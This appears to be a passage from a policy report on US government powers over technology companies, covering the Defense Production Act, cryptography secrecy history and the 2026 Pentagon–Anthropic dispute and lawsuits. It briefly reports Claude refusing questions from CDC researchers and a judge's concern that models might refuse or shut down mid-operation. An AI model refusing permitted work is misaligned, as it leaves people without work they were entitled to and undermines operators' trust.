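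The government pays for what it orders, and other customers cannot sue the company for delays the order causes. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order can face a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. By default, though, a company may turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers how this would apply to an AI model. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act because Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If he demanded the same model without those restrictions, he could argue that he was ordering an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the product and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude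 to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government in this argument.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts might also treat training decisions as speech, in which case the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. No judge had to decide, because the administration apparently dropped the threat that week and called Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, as Lawfare reported.

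Mark and Scher doubt that the government could use the Act to stop a company from publishing its model weights, since Congress wrote it to secure supplies. In 2023, President Biden used another part of the Act to order AI companies to report on their training runs. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it.

Congress must renew the Act regularly. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress presumably extended it, since The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked its financing powers for oil production on 22 October. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the president can now decide for himself when national defence requires priority orders. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April would allow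 these orders only in a declared national, natural or public health emergency, so a president would have to declare one before using them against an AI company.

### Taking property and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but the president needs a statute authorising it. The Defense Production Act let the president requisition property until Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

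The US government can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. Since 1910 the owner has been able to sue for payment, but not to stop the use. In 1917, when lawsuits over the Wright brothers' patents and others were holding up aircraft production, Congress voted a million dollars to buy or condemn the basic patents, but the manufacturers agreed to share them instead.

The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay for any model weights it seized. Courts usually award the market value. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at its share sale, which gives a rough idea of what nationalising it could cost. A copy of one model might cost much less, since the company would keep the original, but a judge would have few comparable sales to go by.

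### One discovery, two employers

Cryptographers encountered several of these laws. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which an enemy might intercept. Public-key encryption removes this problem because the receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a different key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined, found a practical method. The next year their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), about the discoveries but made little use of them and kept them from the public until December 1997, a month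 after Ellis died.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption and a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found essentially the same system as Cocks, now called RSA.

A toy version of RSA starts with two prime numbers, 3 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power of her secret number, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could also calculate the 7, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

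Cocks at GCHQ and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman at MIT discovered the same mathematics. Cocks could not publish without breaking the Official Secrets Act, whereas the MIT researchers published their method and the university patented it. The comparison is imperfect because people who join an intelligence agency have already accepted secrecy. GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years, but the method was public after four. Even an employer that silenced its staff completely could delay the technology only until someone outside found it.

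### The secrecy orders of 1978

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the professional body that published Hellman's work, warning that discussing cryptography at international meetings might break the arms-export rules. Stanford's lawyer said the university could defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him but might not be able to defend his students. So Hellman presented two students' work for them at a conference that October.

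The following April, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders at the NSA's request on two private inventions. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a device to encrypt computer data. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a voice scrambler for radios. Davida's chancellor protested, and Nicolai went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, admitted that Davida's order had been a mistake. The inquiries that followed led to the 1980 House report on compensation.

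Inman then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and NSA officials recommended that authors send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Davida still dissented. The plan was like Breit's committee of 1940, except that people had no war as a reason to accept it. Many authors took part, and the NSA seldom objected.

When the NSA did object, employers were more willing to comply than academics. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, designed some encryption methods at Xerox. Xerox showed his paper to the NSA and agreed to its request not to publish. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on the internet. The government took no action against Gilmore.

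### PGP and Snuffle

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP, a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with public keys. He gave it away because he feared that Congress was about to require communications companies to let the government read messages. A friend posted it on American networks, and it soon spread abroad. Encryption software was then on the State Department's list of munitions.

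The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's full source code as a book. The government treated printed code as ordinary publishing, so a reader in Europe could buy the book and scan it, although sending the same text on a disk required a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, which turned a hash function (a way of scrambling data that the rules let anyone export) into an encryption system. He asked the State Department whether he could publish his paper and code, and in 1993 it told him that he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled that source code, the text programmers write, is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

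An appeal court agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, but withdrew its decision so that more judges could hear the case. In January 2000, before they heard it, the Commerce Department, which had taken over the rules, let people export published source code if they notified the government. Bernstein had won in practice, but the case set no binding precedent.

### Why the researchers largely won

Some of the knowledge that the US government tried to restrict was already abroad. In January 1987 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on a method that three Israeli researchers had devised for proving one's identity. They had already lectured about it in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within days. By 1999 a George Washington University survey had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

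An encryption program also needs no scarce material, such as uranium, that the government could control. Any home computer could run PGP, and any programmer could copy it.

Businesses wanted encryption too, especially once people started shopping online. The export rules made American software companies sell foreigners a version with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while Americans could buy 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days with borrowed computers. The companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, so they lobbied for looser rules. Their lobbying probably did as much as Bernstein's lawsuit to change the rules.

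The courts mattered mainly because they made the old encryption export rules risky to defend. A researcher could spend years under investigation without ever going before a judge, as Zimmermann did. Bernstein's lawsuit forced the government to justify the rules in court.

The state did keep strong encryption out of most exported products for about a decade, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weak keys.

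### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider whether Congress could make dangerous AI research secret from the moment it is created, as it did with nuclear data. They think Congress would have to pass a new law, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies claim powers of great economic or political importance without clear authority from Congress.

The law would then have to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them partly for other people to read. They think courts would probably not protect the model's weights, because nobody can read them as an argument. The government could therefore stop a company from publishing a model's weights more easily than it could stop a professor from publishing the algorithm used to train it.

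A ban on publishing research would have to meet Stewart's test of direct and irreparable damage. When Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, they could not point to any destruction by AI comparable to what the government knew the bomb could do. AI models have since broken into real organisations, which gives government lawyers more evidence, but those incidents fell far short of irreparable damage to the country.

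A law requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. Even if releasing a model counts as speech, courts accept licensing when officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Since Bernstein's case, courts have often upheld limits on software, including files for printing guns, because of what the software does.

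Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons, because many more people understand AI than understood hydrogen bombs, and even the *Progressive* ban ended when somebody else published similar information. But frontier models, unlike encryption, require large numbers of advanced chips to develop, so a government that controls the supply of those chips can restrict who trains a model without silencing anybody.

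### China's legal duties

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Some Chinese rules resemble American ones. An inventor in China must get a security review before applying for a patent abroad, and the state can requisition civilian property for defence and pay compensation.

Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and has generally barred researchers from publishing a flaw before a fix is ready. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the government.

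Outsiders cannot tell how often Chinese agencies use their powers, and a company that wants to keep selling to the state may comply without an order. The clearest difference between the two countries is that an American company can ask an independent judge to block an order, while a Chinese company cannot, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Rozenshtein expects an American company facing a Defense Production Act order to comply under protest and ask a court to block it, which a judge can do within days.

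## The US government and the AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic had supplied American defence agencies since 2024 and wanted to continue, but it disagreed with the Pentagon about the terms. The Pentagon at first threatened to make the company supply its Claude models. By March 2026 it was trying to get rid of them instead, and that month Anthropic asked two courts to block the Pentagon.

### Willing suppliers

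In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or hurt people. After the news site The Intercept noticed the change, a spokesperson said some national-security work suited OpenAI's mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software from hackers. By December, OpenAI was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

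Other companies relaxed their rules too. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had defence contracts worth up to $200 million each.

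The companies gave reasons much like Szilard's in 1939. Google and OpenAI wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain military superiority over autocracies. In January 2026 he wrote that AI should support national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026).

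Unlike Szilard, the companies were selling a product, but their defence contracts were too small to explain much. Anthropic's two-year contract could bring in about $100 million a year. That was less than one per cent of the company's revenue in February 2026, when it was running at $14 billion a year, and about a fifth of one per cent by May, when revenue had passed $47 billion a year.

### What Anthropic had already handed over

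The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). From March 2025 the military had Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for eighteen months.

Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations (breaking into an opponent's computers). They had to agree not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

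These limits were promises in a contract, and Anthropic relied on the military to keep them. After delivering the model, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or see what the military asked it to do. In practice, the company had handed over the model almost completely before the dispute began.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, in a memo on AI strategy, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

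### The two refusals

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contracts for three months. Amodei gave a different kind of reason for each refusal.

He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. A better model might remove this objection, so Anthropic was not refusing permanently.

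He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered, and that better models would make the problem worse. For example, a government agency can buy commercial records of where people's phones have been. Analysts could never read all of them, but a model could, and it could combine them with other records into a file on almost anyone. Each purchase might be lawful, and terms allowing "all lawful uses" would then let the agency compile the whole file.

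The Pentagon's case is stronger than the insults that later accompanied it suggest. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the main argument, that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public rather than to Amodei, whom nobody elected. The institute, a think tank allied with Trump, adds that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a danger in the field even if he means no harm.

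In a sworn statement, Michael recalled a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could ask for an exception to one of the two limits, but would have to call the company in real time. An officer facing an incoming missile would not want to make that call. A senior official also told Axios that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was impractical. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for each task.

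Anthropic could reply that suppliers routinely set terms and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to end the contract but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile,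 because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

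That last sentence was the most dangerous for Anthropic because the company rents its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon. Taken literally, Hegseth's sentence would have cut Anthropic off from the computers it needs to train and run its models, and owning the weights would have been of little use without them.

Michael did not sign the four-page memo justifying the designation until 2 March, and Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. In the memo, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable or alter Claude during a war. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

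### What the rivals accepted

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. According to The Decoder, by mid-February OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop their usual safeguards for the Pentagon's work, and one of them had already accepted use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI announced a new agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. By 1 May the Pentagon had cleared xAI, Google and six other companies to supply AI to its classified systems.

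OpenAI says its agreement contains nearly the same limits that Anthropic wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI published in July, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

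It is unclear why the Pentagon would blacklist Anthropic over limits that it accepted from OpenAI. One possible explanation is that OpenAI let the Pentagon decide what counts as surveillance or as directing a weapon, so the limits never block anything officials consider lawful. Amodei thought so, and in a leaked memo to staff he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He also thought that the administration disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. He was not a neutral judge of OpenAI, which had just taken his customer, but Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the remaining gap in wording was small.

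### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each designation had to be challenged in a different court. Anthropic filed suits in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, and later won one and lost the other.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
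| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need bad intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin decided the San Francisco case. For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for it. Even then, the government could win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

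Lin relied heavily on what officials had said at the time. Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and sanctimonious rhetoric. In a memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. During two years of business under the same limits, nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the story. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic.

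She also struck down Trump's ban for most of the agencies that had acted on it, along with Hegseth's order to contractors. But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

In Washington, three appeal judges had already refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit issued its *Order* (2026) on 8 April, when the United States was at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

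The same three judges ruled on 25 September. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that on this reading the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

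Katsas worried that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during an operation. He based his concern on two incidents, both of which Lin had considered.

In the first incident, Claude refused to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation. Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas treated the incident as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether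 Claude would behave as expected.

Katsas had a point about training. Unlike a contract, a refusal that Anthropic had trained into a model could stop a missile, and an officer might discover it at the worst moment. But the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it, and any company's model may refuse something unexpectedly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The majority was satisfied that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

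Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official threat to national security. She thought Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that is open about its restrictions. Michael's later explanation on CNBC somewhat supports her view. He did not mention sabotage, and called Anthropic a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do".

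As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the two results are compatible because the majority accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive and held only that the 2018 law does not require one. The courts' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin's seems better supported, since the president and Hegseth announced the punishment and their reasons for it days before the risk assessment was complete.

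On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took the meaning of key words from a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Seventeen former security officials, including a former director of national intelligence, filed a supporting brief. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them calling the designation a "sham process" in which the conclusion came first.

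The government told the D.C. Circuit on 18 November that Anthropic's case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

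### Who turned off Fable 5

While the lawsuits were going on, another department, Commerce, restricted who could use two of Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June Commerce told the company to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic then switched both off for all customers. Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June, and the models became available again.

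The government caused the suspension, but Anthropic extended it to all users. The company probably had little choice, since it could hardly check the nationality of every Claude user within a day. The government's wording would also have covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff.

The Commerce Department acted under its power to control exports, though Harris and Cho do not name the regulation. It can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in August 2022. Showing technology to a foreigner in America can count as an export, which would explain the words "inside or outside". But Fable 5's customers receive only its answers, not the model itself, so Anthropic might have argued that it was not exporting anything. The suspension ended after eighteen days without a court ruling on that question.

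Anthropic would also have had a harder time in court than it did against Hegseth. Commerce usually acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most export decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency. Lin had used those rules, as well as the Constitution, to strike down the designation. Ten days before the suspension, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for the government to evaluate frontier models, but the export control was compulsory and took effect immediately.

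### What the quarrel cost each side

Losing the Pentagon's contract barely affected Anthropic's sales, but losing every customer that deals with the Pentagon could have been disastrous. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm after the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

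Lin's injunction in March prevented much of this, and some people liked Anthropic better for refusing. On 28 February Claude was the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. The dispute also did not stop Anthropic from selling shares to the public in November. A smaller company that relied more on defence sales and could not afford two lawsuits might have given in or gone out of business.

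The Pentagon found that it could replace Anthropic, but not immediately. It kept using Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had given the armed forces 180 days to remove Claude, a deadline that fell at the start of September. On 11 September officials still planned to finish moving their classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

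The refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon by about seven months at most, and the Pentagon still had Claude for much of that time. The refusal also did not prevent the uses that Anthropic objected to, since other companies' models were available. But it made the terms on which the military uses AI a public question. Hegseth's clause might otherwise have gone into every contract without attracting much attention.

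The government behaved as though it had no equally good substitute for Anthropic's Mythos in finding software flaws. Amodei met White House officials in April to discuss the model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. On 1 December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud service for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Organisations in an earlier trial said they had confirmed at least 129,000 software flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious these were or how many have been fixed. The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst using Mythos reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, a job that used to take a larger team months.

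Anthropic's case is good evidence that a company can refuse particular terms and survive. It is not an example of a company that tried to keep AI from the government, because Anthropic has kept offering the government its technology throughout the dispute.

### A government AGI project

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He worried about foreign spies, and he thought it absurd to let the head of a start-up command a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, when the country would never have let a private firm improvise with atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

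Aschenbrenner thought the government's AGI project might work through contracts, as when the air force orders an aircraft from Lockheed Martin, with the laboratories, the cloud companies and the government in a joint venture. He did not expect soldiers to occupy OpenAI's offices. Maxwell Tabarrok replied that the air force gets its bombers without owning the factories. Their views are closer than they first appear, but they disagree about who would control the research. An ordinary defence contractor can still sell airliners to the public and turn down a contract, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the national-security agencies to run AGI development.

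Events in 2026 partly support each of them. The government took a close interest in frontier models, as Aschenbrenner predicted, and in June its export order led Anthropic to switch off two of them for eighteen days. But the government did not take over research. It expelled a leading laboratory from its classified networks, although the forecast implied it would bring that laboratory in, and it bought from competitors, which is possible only while there are several. Anthropic then sold shares to the public. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still more than a year away, and a war or a serious accident could change minds quickly.

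There are serious arguments for nationalisation. A state can guard a laboratory better than a company can. If there were only one American project, it would not have to cut corners on safety to beat an American rival, and it could pause without falling behind one. Elected officials would control the most powerful technology in the country, and the public would own the profits.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubted much of this in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merged project would have more computing power and perhaps a longer lead over China, but it might also alarm China into racing harder. It might have better security but would attract more determined spies. They tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, mainly because a single project would have no rivals to check it, and whoever led it could become too powerful.

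The Anthropic dispute illustrates this worry well. Anthropic could object to mass surveillance because it was a private company with other customers and a right to sue. The director of a national laboratory would have had to obey Hegseth or resign, and the public might never have heard about the disagreement. People who trust elected officials more than technology executives can answer that Congress should forbid mass surveillance, not a supplier, though Congress had not yet done so when Anthropic refused.

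Nationalisation also poses a practical problem, because a government could seize a laboratory's computers and model weights but could not compel its researchers to come to work. Groves could count on the Second World War to keep physicists at Los Alamos, whereas many of Anthropic's staff could retire rather than work for the government.

A state project would almost certainly be secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his equity to speak freely about OpenAI, argued against such secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He argued that a few hundred insiders, rushed and cut off from other experts, would be more likely to miss signs that a model was not under control. They would also be deciding the future of people who did not know a decision was coming. He wanted developers to tell the public what their models can do and publish their reasons for believing the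 models are safe.

Aschenbrenner would answer that openness helps China. That is a strong objection to publishing weights and training methods but a weak one to publishing test results, because a rival who learns what a model can do still has to work out how to build one. Even so, knowing that something is possible can be valuable to a rival.

### Asking the state for a veto

Some of the strongest calls for state power have come from the companies, including Amodei's plan to let regulators block frontier models. In his essay of 30 November, he suggested limiting the training or release of models whose abilities have outpaced their safeguards, according to fraza.ua's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*.

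OpenAI has asked for less. It supports federal testing of advanced models, and in an October letter to California's governor it backed yearly independent audits and a requirement for "effective shutdown controls", Broadband Breakfast reports. It also wants Congress to legislate on the riskiest military uses of AI. None of these proposals would clearly let an official forbid a model's release. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, and the company called the lawsuit unfair.

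Anthropic's request for a government veto over its models is consistent with its lawsuit against the government for interfering with its business. A veto would let officials make a company withhold a dangerous model, whereas Hegseth wanted to dictate the terms on which Anthropic handed over its models. Someone can support that veto and still believe officials should not be able to demand a model's use against Americans.

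In practice the two powers are harder to separate, because an official who can block a model can also offer to approve it if the company drops an awkward clause from a defence contract. There is no evidence that Commerce did this in June, but Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon at the time, and it had no published standard it could use to show that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. A law with the safeguards that courts already expect of licensing systems would reduce this danger.

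## When staff refuse together

When a company agrees to supply the military, its employees can still refuse to do the work. Norbert Wiener's experience shows how little one person may achieve by refusing. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a paper for a government research committee during the Second World War. A researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company later asked him for a copy. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947).

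Wiener thought that guided missiles could only be used to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He wrote that scientists who build such weapons end up giving unlimited power to the people they trust least. But the government owned the paper, and he conceded that the researcher could get it from the government with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma". Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* reports that in January 1947 he also cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

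He had more control over papers he had not yet written, and he told the researcher that he did not expect to publish anything militarists could misuse. But he could not stop other mathematicians from having the same ideas, and missile development went ahead without him.

### What gives staff power

An employer will usually give in if losing the objectors would harm it more than doing what they ask. The harm depends on how scarce their skills are and how long it takes to replace them, and it rises steeply when many leave at once.

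Suppose a team has 20 engineers, and each can take on 10% more work for a while. If one leaves, the other 19 can do all of her work. If ten leave, the remaining ten can do the work of eleven, so nine people's work goes undone.

An engineer who resigns alone gives up her salary and probably changes nothing, so she wants to know whether others will go too. A petition helps her find out, because she can count the names before she risks her job.

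The employer also considers what it would lose by conceding. It would lose little by dropping a small contract, but it may be unwilling to offend a government that can blacklist it.

### Project Maven

In 2018 protests by Google's staff led the company to let a military contract lapse. Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, partly to help find targets. That April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

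A week later Google published a set of AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It did not rule out other military work. That October it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might conflict with the principles.

The signers made up almost 5 per cent of Google's staff, and most could easily have found other jobs. Giving in to them was also cheap, since the Maven contract was worth about $9 million at first, less than 0.01 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Executives had hoped, though, that it would lead to much more.

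The Pentagon continued Maven after Google's engineers refused to help with it. By the end of 2019 Palantir, a data-analysis company, had reportedly taken over Google's part of the work. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Anthropic was founded to make AI safe, but by early 2026 military staff were using its model Claude through Palantir's Maven software, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*.

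Google's promise lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 the company removed the list of forbidden uses and kept a looser test of whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. When Google bought his company, DeepMind, in 2014, it promised that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes.

Hassabis later insisted that the principles had not changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, disputes this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He argues that a principle has to commit a company in advance, and that nobody can violate a policy of deciding each case as it comes up.

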